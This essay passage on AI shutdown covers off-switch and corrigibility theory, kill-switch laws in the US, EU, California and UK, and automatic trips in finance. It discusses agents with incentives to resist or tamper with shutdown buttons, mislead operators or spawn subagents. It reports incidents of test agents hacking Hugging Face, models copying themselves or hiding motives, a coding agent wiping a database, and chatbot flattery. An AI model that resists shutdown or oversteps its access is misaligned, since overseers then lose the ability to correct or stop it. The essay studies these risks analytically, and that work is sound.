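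More generally, let G be the probability of a good plan times its gain, and L the probability of a bad plan times its loss. If the human has an error rate e, waiting is worth (1 − e)G − eL. This exceeds the value of acting, G − L, if e is below L / (G + L), which is about 9.5 per cent for the confident robot. The doubtful robot in the earlier example would otherwise switch itself off, so waiting only has to be worth more than 0, which requires e to be below G / (G + L), or about 43 per cent. A human whose error rate is between these two limits is therefore reliable enough for the doubtful robot to wait for, but not for the confident one.

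The type of mistake matters too. Nearly all the loss in the second example comes from the human stopping good plans. If the human never does that but misses a share m of the bad plans, waiting is worth 9.5 − m, which is never less than the 8.5 from acting. In this model, a supervisor who stops too many good plans gives the robot a reason to disable the switch, but one who only misses bad plans does not. Since people who watch for rare faults often become more reluctant to raise the alarm, a robot may keep deferring to a supervisor who fails to stop its bad plans.

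Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that an overconfident agent is hard to correct, while one with too little confidence is ineffective, so designers can't solve the problem by making the robot as unsure as possible. They also assume that the robot learns about U only from the human's decision. A robot with another source of information might disable the switch, learn what it needs and then decide for itself.

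Later versions of the game make the result look less secure. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), when the human is not fully rational, uncertainty is necessary but not sufficient for a robot to leave the switch alone. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024), the human and the AI each know things the other does not, and giving either of them more information can make the AI defer more often or less often. A company therefore can't assume that an AI will defer more to a better-informed supervisor.

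### An error in the goal

The off-switch result also requires the robot to have the right idea of what the human might value. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows that the result can fail if a programmer gets this wrong. In CIRL (cooperative inverse reinforcement learning), the approach behind the off-switch game, a machine learns what people value from how they act.

In Carey's example, a risky action is worth 2 in half of all cases and −50 in the other half, while a safe action is always worth 1. The human knows which case applies. One robot in ten has a sign error, so it calculates that the risky action is worth 54 when it is worth −50. The robot is faulty and the action dangerous in 5 per cent of cases, which lowers the average value by 2.5. The remaining cases are worth at most 2 each, too little to make up for this loss, so the human would be better off without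 the robot.

Adding an off switch doesn't help if the robot decides whether to obey it. The human's order to shut down is evidence about which of the two cases applies, but it can't change the faulty robot's choice, because the robot expects the risky action to be better in both. Carey's objection is that the robot can lose its incentive to obey when something else in the system has gone wrong, which is the situation people want an off switch for.

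If programmers instead hard-code the robot to stop on command, the human can ask for the safe action and shut down any robot that starts the risky one. Each sound robot then yields 1 and each faulty one yields 0, for an average of 0.9. But the loss returns if the robot can find a course of action during which nobody can give the command. Carey therefore wants a shutdown module small enough for engineers to verify, inside a system that has no incentive to remove it.

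### Compensating the agent for shutdown

One way to remove that incentive is to ensure the agent loses nothing by shutting down. Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, imagined a person holding a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the first sign of betrayal. An AI with something to lose would try to seize the detonator, so Armstrong proposed making the AI indifferent to the explosion.

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, applied this idea to a shutdown button. They call a system corrigible if it cooperates when its creators try to correct it, despite its incentives to resist. Say the agent values its normal task at N and shutting down at S. If someone presses the button, the agent receives S plus a compensation of

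E[N, if nobody presses] − E[S, if somebody presses]

If the system expects a value of 8 from the task and 1 from shutting down, adding 7 as compensation for shutting down makes the two outcomes equal. With less compensation it would still resist, and with more it would try to get the shutdown button pressed.

An indifferent agent has no reason to look after the button, though. Carey notes that it would use the button's parts for something else if it could gain even a trivial amount by doing so. It also has no reason to build the button into other programs it creates. *Human Control* (2023) covers those programs by defining a system as shut down only if its subagents are off as well.

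*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves more broadly that no single reward function can make an agent meet all the criteria for corrigibility across a wide class of environments if the agent simply maximises its total discounted reward. The proof does not rule out agents that rank some aims above others. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) uses such a ranking, making obedience to a shutdown order infinitely more important than any task. With a finite penalty of 1,000 for resisting, an agent would still resist to complete a task worth 2,000. Perez stresses that infinite priority works only if the surrounding infrastructure can cope when the system stops. For example, an autopilot that obeys instantly during a landing could kill everyone on board.

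### Thornley's three theorems

Thornley, a philosopher, looked for features that would lead an agent to interfere with its shutdown button, whatever its goal. In his first theorem, he proves that under six conditions, an agent that can change the chance of someone pressing the button will lower that chance if it prefers the button unpressed and raise it if it prefers the button pressed. Most of the conditions sound harmless. For example, the agent thinks at least one step ahead and prefers a higher chance of an outcome it likes. It also has no preference about tampering with the button in itself.

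The second theorem suggests that useful agents will usually have such a preference. Thornley's example is an agent that discovers facts and can have a short or a long life before shutdown. In either life it might discover anything from 0 to 5 facts, and it always prefers more facts to fewer in a life of the same length. That gives 36 ways to pair a short life with a long one. If the agent is indifferent between 3 facts in a short life and 2 in a long one, it must prefer 4 in the short life to 2 in the long one. By this reasoning, it can be indifferent about at most 6 pairs, so it has a preference about at least 30.

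According to the third theorem, patient agents will make sacrifices to manipulate the shutdown button. An agent that would give up 50 facts now to discover 101 later would also give up the same 50 to prevent a shutdown that would stop it from discovering those 101. More patient agents would give up more. People can't solve this by building impatient agents, because an agent that never works towards a later gain is of little use.

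Thornley doubts that people could be confident in the obvious remedy, which is to train agents to dislike tampering with the shutdown button. An agent might learn not to block the button but still build a decoy, mislead the operator or ask another agent to interfere. Its aversion might also hold in training but fail later, when it could gain much more by tampering.

### Agents that ignore how long they will run

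Thornley proposes giving up completeness, a condition of the second and third theorems. An agent with complete preferences either prefers one of two options or is exactly indifferent between them. People often have neither attitude. Someone who can't choose between becoming a lawyer and becoming a musician will probably still be undecided if the lawyer's salary rises by £100. If she had been exactly indifferent, the extra £100 would have made her choose law.

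*Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) describes an agent that has preferences only between lives of the same length. Given two short lives, it prefers the one with 5 facts to the one with 4, but it has no preference between any short life and any long one. Together with other conditions, this makes the agent maximise expected utility while ignoring how likely each length of life is.

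An invented example shows why this could keep an agent from blocking its shutdown button. The agent expects to discover 4 facts in a short life and 10 in a long one, and the two lengths are equally likely. Blocking the button would guarantee a long life but use up the time needed to discover one fact. An ordinary agent blocks the button, because it expects 9 facts if it does and an average of 7 if it doesn't. An agent that gives the two lengths fixed, equal weights leaves the button alone, because it values blocking at (3 + 9) / 2 = 6 facts, which is less than 7.

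Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, have begun to train agents and language models in this way, using a reward that penalises an agent for repeatedly choosing the same length. In simple grid games, the trained agents came close to the best possible scores both for neutrality about length and for performance within each length. This is early evidence that the training can work, but a grid game offers few ways to interfere with a shutdown button, so the results don't show that the training would hold in a system with internet access.

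Thorstad objects that the method makes agents less useful. In one game, the agent has two steps to collect coins but can gain three more steps by moving onto a button. An ordinary agent learns to press the button if that leads to more coins, while a neutral agent chooses at random between the short and long game. If the short game yielded 1 coin and the long one 1,000, the neutral agent would average about 500. Cullen and colleagues accept that their measure of usefulness differs from the number of coins. Some loss is hard to avoid, since people often want a system to keep itself running until it has finished the job.

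Perez describes the opposite approach, which Vincent Conitzer proposed in 2026, of building an agent whose main goal is for people to switch it off. The agent would have no reason to resist shutdown, but it might misbehave if that were the quickest way to get someone to press the button.

### Does a request to stop change the agent's mind?

Thorstad also doubts that Thornley's theorems show that dangerous agents would resist shutdown. His dog would rather eat something disgusting it has picked up than not, but drops it when asked. An agent might likewise prefer to keep running until someone asks it to stop, and then prefer to comply. The request also carries information, as in the off-switch game, because people who urgently demand a shutdown have probably seen a danger. To predict that an agent would resist during a catastrophe, one has to assume that, even after an emphatic warning, it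 is badly confused about what people want or hardly cares.

Thorstad is right that the theorems alone don't make such resistance likely. But an agent about to cause a catastrophe is probably confused or indifferent in some way, or it would have chosen differently. Carey's faulty robot received a clear order and was programmed to take human wishes into account, yet a sign error made the order irrelevant. Thorstad's argument is a good reason to expect most agents to obey most requests, but it gives less assurance about the few cases where people most need the switch.

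### An obedient system can still stop too late

Even if a robot never resisted being switched off, the stopping delay would remain. The off-switch game puts the human in the loop, because the robot announces its plan and waits as long as necessary for someone who can judge what the plan is worth. Many real systems start acting without waiting, while a person watches. The earlier plan was worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4. If the robot starts it at once but stops the instant the human tells it to, and a bad plan does 15 of its 20 units of damage before the human recognises it, the expected value is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 15 = 0. The robot is then worth no more than one that stays switched off, even though it obeys perfectly and its supervisor always reaches the right verdict.

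If a runaway system is one that people try and fail to stop, this robot could never be one, because every attempt to stop it succeeds. The same was true of Facebook's ranking formula, despite the two-year delay.

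## At what point do shutdown laws allow a stop?

A company doesn't need a law to switch off its own AI system. Shutdown laws matter when the company can't stop the system or doesn't want to. Most of the recent proposals would require a working way to stop the system in advance but let a government order a stop only after something has gone wrong. They differ in who must be able to stop the system, who may order a stop, and what must happen before they can.

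### The AI Kill Switch Act

On 23 July 2026, the Democrat Ted Lieu of California and the Republican Nathaniel Moran of Texas introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) in the US House of Representatives. It would apply to an AI system only if the system took more than $100 million worth of computing power to develop, and the company offers it to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year.

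The revenue test, read literally, excludes a new model in its first year because the model earned nothing the year before. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) could correct this, since the bill requires it to update the definitions of covered companies and systems by rule.

#### What companies would have to be able to do

Within 90 days of enactment, DHS would have to require companies to have the technical ability to stop a system from producing output, cut off users' access to it, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the system down.

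DHS would also have to consider requiring graduated measures when there is evidence of a "credible risk" of an incident. A company might slow the system down, disable one capability, suspend the system, shut it down, or move dependent services to a backup or an earlier version.

The credible-risk standard covers what companies must be able to do and gives the government no power to order a stop. The government's emergency power begins later, although Brad Carson, president of the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation, praised the bill for letting the government act when a deployed system poses a credible risk of catastrophe.

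#### When the government could order a stop

The Secretary of Homeland Security could issue an order only after determining, in consultation with the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, that a covered incident "has occurred". Any of these would count:

- sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut the system down
- conduct that the developer or operator did not intend and that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage
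- concealment by the system of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
- a "loss-of-control scenario", in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend

The bill's examples of loss of control are a system disobeying instructions in a high-stakes setting, changing its own safety restrictions, subverting a monitor, and gaining unauthorised access to its own weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

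Only the second kind of incident requires harm. If DHS could act only on that kind, a fault that cost the public $1 million a day would have to continue for 100 days first. Deaths can also be slow to count, because a chatbot might contribute to ten suicides long before anyone connected them. The other three kinds let DHS act before anyone is hurt, but only once the system has visibly misbehaved. If researchers discovered that a popular model could reliably help people poison a city's water, and nobody had yet tried, DHS would have no clear basis for an order.

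#### After the order

The company would have to comply "as soon as practicable", keep the weights and records for investigators, notify users, and confirm that it had carried out the order. DHS would then check compliance by audit or inspection and report to Congress.

A company would have 48 hours to petition the Secretary to reconsider, but it would have to obey the order in the meantime. The Secretary would have five days to answer, and silence would count as a refusal. The company would also have 60 days to ask a federal appeals court in Washington to review the order. The bill sets no end date for an order and no conditions for restarting, which is a notable gap because OpenAI's agents were back on the internet within about a day of its restart in July.

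A company could be fined up to $20 million a day for defying an order and $2 million a day for other violations. A company that earns more than $7.3 billion a year from a system takes in over $20 million a day, so it might lose less by paying the fine than by stopping. DHS could then refer the case to the Attorney General, who could take the company to court.

Under the bill, a technical defect also does not count as a violation if the company corrects it within 30 days of discovering it. A quick repair might therefore have been enough for OpenAI to avoid any violation when its automatic shutdown failed in September.

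### Would the bill have covered the incidents behind it?

The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu says in *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) that the bill addresses problems caused by two recent incidents. In one, agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face. In the other, the government clamped down on two Anthropic models with advanced hacking abilities. DHS probably could not have issued an emergency order in either case.

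#### The Hugging Face attack

A covered incident must happen "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means attacking or provoking a system to find its weaknesses. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports both this exclusion and the breach, which began inside an OpenAI test and involved a model the company had not released.

DHS could argue that the agents left the test when they broke into Hugging Face's servers. The bill defines red-teaming as testing "in a controlled environment", and those servers were not part of one. But the exclusion also covers "other structured testing", which the bill doesn't define. OpenAI could reply that the agents were still trying to complete the test when they attacked, and a court might agree.

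The bill also may not cover the unreleased model. Broadband Breakfast reads the bill as covering only systems that a company offers to others. OpenAI would certainly qualify as a covered company because of its released models, but the bill doesn't make clear whether its research models would then be covered too.

The text on Lieu's website has a drafting date of 13 July, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the attack and eight days before OpenAI publicly took responsibility for it. The attack can't have influenced that draft, but it gave the sponsors a strong reason to introduce the bill, and they did so without removing the exclusion.

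The exclusion is sensible because companies would have a reason to test less if every bad test result counted as an incident. Testers often tell a model that they are about to shut it down, for example, to see whether it resists. Congress could keep this protection for behaviour that stays inside a test and remove it when a system reaches somebody else's computers. CNBC reported in August that Anthropic's and Meta's models had also hacked other companies during cybersecurity tests.

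Even without the exclusion, a government order would probably have come too late. Companies would have 15 days to report an incident after learning of it. If the 27 June alert had started that period, OpenAI's report would have been due on 12 July, when the agents were already inside Hugging Face's systems. DHS would not have known which company to order until 20 July, when OpenAI linked its agents to the attack and blocked the evaluation.

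#### The clampdown on Anthropic's models

In June, the Commerce Department placed export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic said the government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards (Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill*, 2026). Under the bill, a weakness found by researchers is not in itself a covered incident, so the government would probably still have had to rely on export law, which Lieu's office called an awkward way to shut a system down.

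### Article 14 of the EU's AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act sets no condition that must be met before a person may stop a high-risk AI system. Companies that make these systems must design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate, the overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse its output, and interrupt it so that it halts in a safe state, which matters for a system such as an autopilot.

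High-risk uses include recruitment, credit scoring and border control, as well as safety components in products such as medical devices. Other articles of the Act require an organisation using such a system to suspend it if it has reason to think the system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights. They also allow national authorities to order a system's withdrawal. The Act therefore requires a stop on suspicion of a risk, which is earlier than the American bill would allow one.

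Article 14 goes further for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces from a street camera. With some exceptions, at least two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, which puts humans in the loop. Skitka's experiment is a reason for caution about this rule, because adding a second person did not significantly reduce errors.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act would have required a stop button for very few of the systems whose failures started this debate. The Act excludes weapons, and its list of high-risk uses does not include ordinary chatbots or social media feeds. A separate article lets the European Commission request that a company restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, such as one behind a chatbot.

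Article 14 does not apply yet either. It was due to take effect for most high-risk systems in August 2026, but an amendment called the Digital Omnibus postponed it to 2 December 2027 for most listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) that the amendment entered into force on 27 July.

### California's second attempt

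In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have barred developers from training the most expensive models until they were able to fully shut them down. Each developer would have had to describe in a safety plan when it would do so. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. He objected that it targeted models by size and cost, although a smaller model in a sensitive role could be just as dangerous.

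SB 1047 would have applied to models whether or not they had been released, so it would have covered research models like those that attacked Hugging Face. It might still have made little difference in July 2026, because OpenAI could already stop its test runs but didn't know that it needed to.

On 18 September 2026, almost two years after the veto, Newsom signed *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), which gave a state agency until 16 November to recommend changes to the law. *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (Kuang, 2026) described the order as reviving parts of the bill he had vetoed. The order called for an assessment of whether a kill switch would be feasible and effective, with independent organisations checking regularly that it worked, but did not itself require one. Such checks could have caught the fault in OpenAI's automatic shutdown before the company needed the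 shutdown in September.

Newsom published the recommendations on 18 November. They would let state officials order an immediate emergency shutdown of AI systems they deem dangerous, according to Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026). As described, the recommendations would let officials act before any incident, which the AI Kill Switch Act would not allow. However, when officials could act would depend on what "dangerous" means and who decides.

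The recommendations have no legal force until the legislature acts on them, and Newsom leaves office in January. The state has until 1 May 2027 to set out how organisations can apply to do the independent checks. Broadband Breakfast reports that a rival federal bill, the FRONTIER Act as introduced, would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers in areas including third-party audits. One of its sponsors has since outlined a version that would leave stronger state laws in place.

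### The power the UK government turned down

In May 2026 the Labour MP Alex Sobel backed *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026), which would have allowed regulations giving a minister "last-resort powers" to shut down data centres or the AI systems they deploy. The minister could use these powers only after an important network had been compromised, and would need reasonable grounds to believe that an AI system had caused or contributed to the compromise and that this posed a catastrophic risk, such as large-scale disruption to essential services. The catastrophe itself would only have to be reasonably likely.

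Sobel's amendment was more practical than the American bill in some respects. Data centres would have to hold regular emergency exercises, keep a secure channel open to the minister, and complete a review before restarting. The minister would have to report to Parliament within seven days of a shutdown. Like the American bill, though, the amendment might not have applied to the Hugging Face attack, since it covered only AI systems available to a substantial number of people in the UK or to essential services.

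In the House of Lords, the Liberal Democrat Tim Clement-Jones proposed similar powers. ITPro's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* quotes him calling them a "vital safety net" for halting a "runaway system" before it could compromise national infrastructure. His proposal relied on people recognising such a system before it did its worst damage.

Hale (2026) reported in *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences* that the government had rejected the calls by mid-September. The argument in that headline is that a British switch would not protect the country from superintelligent systems built in the United States. Computer Weekly reported that the head of the campaign group ControlAI drew the opposite conclusion from Britain's dependence on foreign AI, arguing that the country would never be truly sovereign if it couldn't shut down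 a model that threatened its security. Both arguments have some merit, since a minister could cut the power to a data centre near London but could only try to block access to a model running in Virginia.

| Proposal or law | Who must be able to stop the system | Who may order a stop | What must have happened first | Status in early December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Companies with the largest AI systems | Secretary of Homeland Security | A covered incident | In a House committee |
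| Article 14 | People assigned to oversee a high-risk system | The overseers can stop it themselves | Nothing | Law, but applies only from December 2027 |
| California's recommendations | Developers of the most advanced models | State officials | Officials deem the system dangerous | Not yet law |
| UK amendment NC12 | Data centre operators | A government minister | An AI-related breach that poses a catastrophic risk | Government opposed to the idea |
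| SB 1047 | Developers of the most expensive models | Mainly the developer | Conditions in the developer's own plan | Vetoed in 2024 |

Lieu wants Congress to pass his bill before its term ends in early January. The bill had at least 11 cosponsors by October, two of them Republicans, according to PolicyRisk. If it fails, he will have to introduce it again, but by then his party will control the House and he will hold the party's fourth-highest post in the chamber.

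### From one account to a whole data centre

An order to shut down AI has to specify what to shut down. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026) distinguishes several levels at which someone can intervene, each controlled by different people. The table gives typical examples.

| Level | Example of a stop | Who usually controls it | Who else may lose service |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Account | Suspend one customer | The company offering the model | Few people, if it is the right account |
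| Model | Stop all output from one model | The developer or a cloud company | Every user of that model |
| Network | Block a group of internet addresses | A network operator | Anyone else who uses those addresses |
| Chip | Disconnect one processor | The data centre's operator | Other programs running on it |
| Data centre | Cut the power | The data centre's operator | Every customer, including those who don't use AI |

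Broader stops disrupt more unrelated services that share the same equipment. Even a narrow order can cause a broad stop if the company lacks the tools to carry it out narrowly. In June 2026, export controls restricted access to Anthropic's models only for foreign nationals. But Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone until the government lifted the controls later that month.

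Officials may still choose a broad stop because they don't know exactly where the trouble is. Suppose investigators think that suspending one account has a 60 per cent chance of halting a rogue agent, stopping the whole model a 90 per cent chance, and cutting off the data centre a 99 per cent chance. These stops would cause losses of 0.01, 1 and 20 respectively. The expected total loss for each is the loss from the stop itself, plus the harm the agent would do if the stop failed multiplied by the chance of failure.

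| Harm if the agent continues | Suspend the account | Stop the model | Cut off the data centre |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.41 | 1.1 | 20.01 |
| 10 | 4.01 | 2 | 20.1 |
| 1,000 | 400.01 | 101 | 30 |

The best target for a stop shifts from the account to the model to the data centre as the harm grows. If the harm develops slowly, officials can shut down the account first and widen the stop only if the agent continues. With better information about where the agent is running, they could use a narrow stop even against a serious threat.

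Feldgoise and colleagues expect that narrow measures, such as blocking an address or removing access, would stop a hacker who misuses a commercial model. An agent that has escaped without its operator's knowledge may require several broader stops and more coordination. Before giving an order, officials need to know where the incident comes from, how to halt it with the least disruption, who controls the mechanism for doing so, and how to check that it worked. For several days in July, nobody at Hugging Face could have said where the incident there came from.

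### Are the triggers too vague?

In *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, Frazier and Klaassen (2026) warn that it remains "dangerously unclear" who would trigger a kill switch, what it would shut off and when its use would be justified. The American definition of loss of control illustrates the problem, because an official could describe almost any unwanted behaviour as the pursuit of an unintended goal. When GPT-4o began to flatter its users, for example, it was unclear whether this was a loss of control or merely the result of bad training by OpenAI.

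Roll Call reported that a federal agency would specify which incidents the bill covers. However, the bill requires DHS to update only the definitions of covered companies and systems, so "incident", the vaguest term, might stay unchanged.

Some vagueness is hard to avoid, because a precise list of failures would leave out the ones nobody foresaw. The bill partly makes up for its broad trigger by requiring that any order be "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident. DHS could hardly justify shutting down ChatGPT for flattering users too much, but it might require OpenAI to restore an earlier version.

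### Who would hold the switch?

The Next Web's *A rogue AI hacked Hugging Face. Now Congress wants a kill switch* notes a drawback of the bill: the Trump administration would decide when to use the power. A government could use it to punish a company it disliked or silence a speech system that embarrassed it. The bill adds to this worry by also covering the suspension of accounts that the Secretary identifies as a risk for breaking a model's terms of service. After an incident, an official could try to add unrelated users to an order.

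Other governments also worry about US shutdown orders, which could cut off a model that a hospital in their country relies on even though they had no part in the order. *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026), a Politico article republished by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, cites a Reuters report that Secretary of State Marco Rubio had asked US diplomats to push back on talk of a "kill switch" on American technology.

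Lieu answers that the government needs "clear authority and process". The Commerce Department has already shown that it will restrict models under a law written for other purposes. A dedicated law would at least provide for a report to Congress and court review. But the bill would leave export controls in place, so officials could keep using them to avoid the bill's conditions. The Secretary would also have to consult the other two officials but would not need their agreement, and an order could take effect without a judge's approval.

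In a poll by the AI Policy Institute, cited by Lieu's office, 86 per cent of voters supported requiring a guaranteed shutdown capability. The poll is weak evidence of support for the emergency power, because people can want companies to have this capability without wanting a particular government to control it.

### Businesses that depend on a stopped model

*House Lawmakers Propose Mandatory Kill Switches for Frontier AI Systems* (TechRepublic, 2026) raises the concern that a shutdown could interrupt every business that has built its services on the model. In an interview with TechTarget, the specialist Bhargava argued that the bill should not reach everyday users of AI. Its legal duties would not apply to a small clinic, which does not have $500 million in AI revenue, but the clinic would still lose its appointment system if DHS shut down the model that system runs on.

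The bill offers some protection by requiring DHS to consider the risk to critical infrastructure and to consider ensuring that companies can move dependent services to a backup, but it does not firmly require a backup. Some companies have begun adding provisions similar to a kill switch to their contracts with AI suppliers. They could also arrange to use a second supplier's model, which would make a shutdown less harmful and officials less reluctant to order one.

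Supporters of the bill argue that reliable controls also help the industry. Mark Beall, president of the AI Policy Network, compared them to the brakes that allow cars to go fast, and expected developers who can stop their agents to win customers in riskier markets. Lieu told CNBC that the bill would not slow companies down in building their models. That is a fair description of the capability requirement, but an order that lasted for months could slow them down.

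### Copies that nobody can reach

A company can shut down only the copies it controls. Semafor's *US lawmakers propose AI kill switch bill* warns that clever models can try to copy themselves across the internet, hide their motives or disable the switch, and that models have already been caught attempting all three. The bill treats such attempts as incidents, which would allow DHS to act on the first one. But if a copy had already reached a rented server abroad, an order to the developer would not stop it, and officials would need help from whoever ran the server or the network.

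Anyone can download an open-weight model, change it and run it on their own machines. In the CNBC interview, republished by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu as *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (2026), Lieu said his bill as written would not affect these models. He called them "a difficult problem", because the companies can't repair a model that other people have already altered. He argued for passing the bill anyway, since the advanced closed models were the ones already hacking other companies.

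That is a good reason to begin with closed models, but it may not hold for long. At the time of the interview, officials in Washington were debating whether to restrict Chinese open-weight models such as Kimi K3, which were quickly catching up with the American ones. Once a developer releases a model's weights, no one can reliably stop all the copies, so a law that allows a stop only after an incident would apply too late.

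## What limits can act before a human does?

Even where the law allows a stop on suspicion alone, someone has to become suspicious first. Engineers can reduce this dependence on human suspicion by limiting a system before it starts. The University of York's *Human control of AI and autonomy* (2019), a post by the safety specialist John McDermid, counts this as human control too, because people who lack the time, knowledge or skill to override a system can still control it by deciding beforehand whether it is safe enough to run.

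Take an AI agent that pays a company's suppliers. The company could limit it in four ways.

| Limit | Example | What it catches | What it misses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Scope limit | The agent can pay only approved suppliers, and at most £5,000 at a time | Any payment outside those bounds, whatever the cause | A thousand wrong payments of £4,999 |
| Automatic trip | The agent halts if it pays more than £50,000 in an hour | Any sudden surge in payments | A small overpayment on every invoice |
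| Staged release | The agent handles one office's invoices for a month before the rest | Faults that appear quickly and often | Rare or slow faults, and those that appear only at full scale |
| Reversible delay | Each payment waits 24 hours, and staff can cancel it until then | Any mistake that someone notices within a day | Mistakes noticed later, and leaked bank details |

A scope limit is the simplest kind because nobody has to detect anything while the system runs. Commanders use one when they restrict the area a drone may search. But an AI purchasing agent limited to approved suppliers will refuse even an honest new one, and staff who tire of adding exceptions may loosen the limit until it hardly restricts anything.

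An automatic trip halts a system when a measured quantity passes a preset limit. Unlike the other three, it can act in a fraction of a second on a fault that nobody foresaw. Financial markets have used trips for decades, and regulators have published detailed accounts of how they worked and failed.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

On 1 August 2012, the American broker Knight Capital lost control of the software that split its customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to stock exchanges. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the fault to Power Peg, code that Knight had stopped using in 2003. A counter made Power Peg stop once it had filled an order. In 2005 Knight moved the counter elsewhere in the software without testing whether Power Peg still worked.

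In July 2012, a technician installing new software missed one of eight servers, which kept the old code. The new software reused an order marker that had once activated Power Peg, a function in the old code. When customers' orders arrived with this marker, seven servers handled them correctly, but the eighth kept sending orders to the market without counting how many shares it had already traded.

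While trying to fill 212 customer orders, Knight made 4 million trades in about 45 minutes. This left it holding $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and owing $3.15 billion of shares it had sold without owning. It lost more than $460 million, or about $10 million a minute.

People had several chances to act sooner. Before the market opened, Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails containing the error "Power Peg disabled", but the emails were not designed as alerts and nobody acted on them. At the opening, senior staff saw the unwanted shares piling up, but their monitoring tool gave no automatic warnings and did not display the limits, which they had to know by heart. Technicians then looked for the fault while the software kept trading. One attempted repair was a rollback, which helps only if the earlier version is sound. Removing the new code from the seven healthy servers made them run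 Power Peg as well.

#### What a cap would have saved

The account where the shares piled up had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not linked that limit to anything that could block orders. Knight's unwanted positions grew by an average of $148 million a minute, so they would have passed $2 million in about a second. If losses were proportional to the size of the positions, a halt at $2 million would have limited the loss to about $140,000. If the halt had taken effect five seconds later, the loss would have been about $1 million.

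A cap on losses would also have helped. At the average rate of loss, Knight would have reached a $10 million cap after about a minute, and stopping then would have saved some $450 million. But this cap would probably have helped less, because software can count shares immediately, while Knight learned its full loss only after disposing of them. An early estimate might have been too low to trigger the cap in time.

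Knight already had automatic shutdowns of this kind for some of one trading group's strategies. It had also had a warning in October 2011, when one of its desks mistakenly used test data to quote prices and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight corrected that desk's system, and the SEC later criticised the firm for preventing only "the exact problem at hand". A cap on the whole firm's positions would have covered both failures, although they had nothing in common except the unwanted trades.

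### The five-second pause in the flash crash

Two years earlier, a trip had worked on a cause its designers had not considered. At 2:32 p.m. on 6 May 2010, an investment firm started a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, on the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes the official report, which says the program aimed to sell at 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. A minimum price would have been a simple scope limit. The program sold faster when other people traded more, even if they were trading only because prices were falling.

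The fast traders and market makers who usually absorb such sales never held more than 6,000 contracts between them. By 2:45:28, buy orders had fallen to less than 1 per cent of their level at the start of the day. The exchange's software then paused trading in the contract for five seconds.

The exchange had designed this pause for chains of stop orders, which are instructions to sell once a price falls to a set level. If filling them would move the price by more than 6 index points, roughly half a per cent, the software stops all trades. People can still place, change or cancel orders during the pause, and an auction then sets a new price. This time, prices stabilised when trading resumed, and by 3:08 p.m. they were nearly back where they had started.

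One episode can't prove that the pause caused the recovery, since buyers might have returned anyway once prices were low enough. But there is some evidence that it did. Many individual shares, for which exchanges did not yet have a coordinated automatic pause, kept falling after the futures had begun to recover. The exchanges introduced such a pause the following month.

### Must someone foresee the effect?

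An automatic trip can catch a problem whose cause nobody foresaw, but it seems to need someone who foresaw the effect. Knight and the futures exchange both support this. Nobody at Knight suspected that Power Peg was still active, but a limit on positions would have stopped it, because someone had realised that large unwanted positions were dangerous. The opposite case is GPT-4o's flattery, which no count of messages or errors would have revealed.

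OpenAI had discussed the risk of flattery, however, so someone must also measure a foreseen effect and make the measurement trigger a halt. Knight had foreseen the effect in its own case and set a numerical limit for it, but did not make the limit trigger a halt.

Setting limits takes less foresight than the claim suggests, because many different failures involve the same few quantities, such as money spent, messages sent, data deleted or connections made to outside computers. A company that limits how much data an agent can delete in a minute doesn't have to predict why the agent would delete it or whom this would hurt, but it does have to choose the quantity carefully. The coding agent that wiped PocketOS's database took about nine seconds, and a limit on the number of commands might not have stopped it if the agent had needed only one or two.

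Automatic limits based on counts, such as messages sent or posts shown, miss some harmful behaviour. A chatbot that gives a hundred wrong answers sends as many messages as one that gives a hundred right ones, and a recommender can promote quarrels without showing more posts. These limits are therefore more useful for actions that software can count than for harm that depends on what a message means.

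### More than a thousand halts in one day

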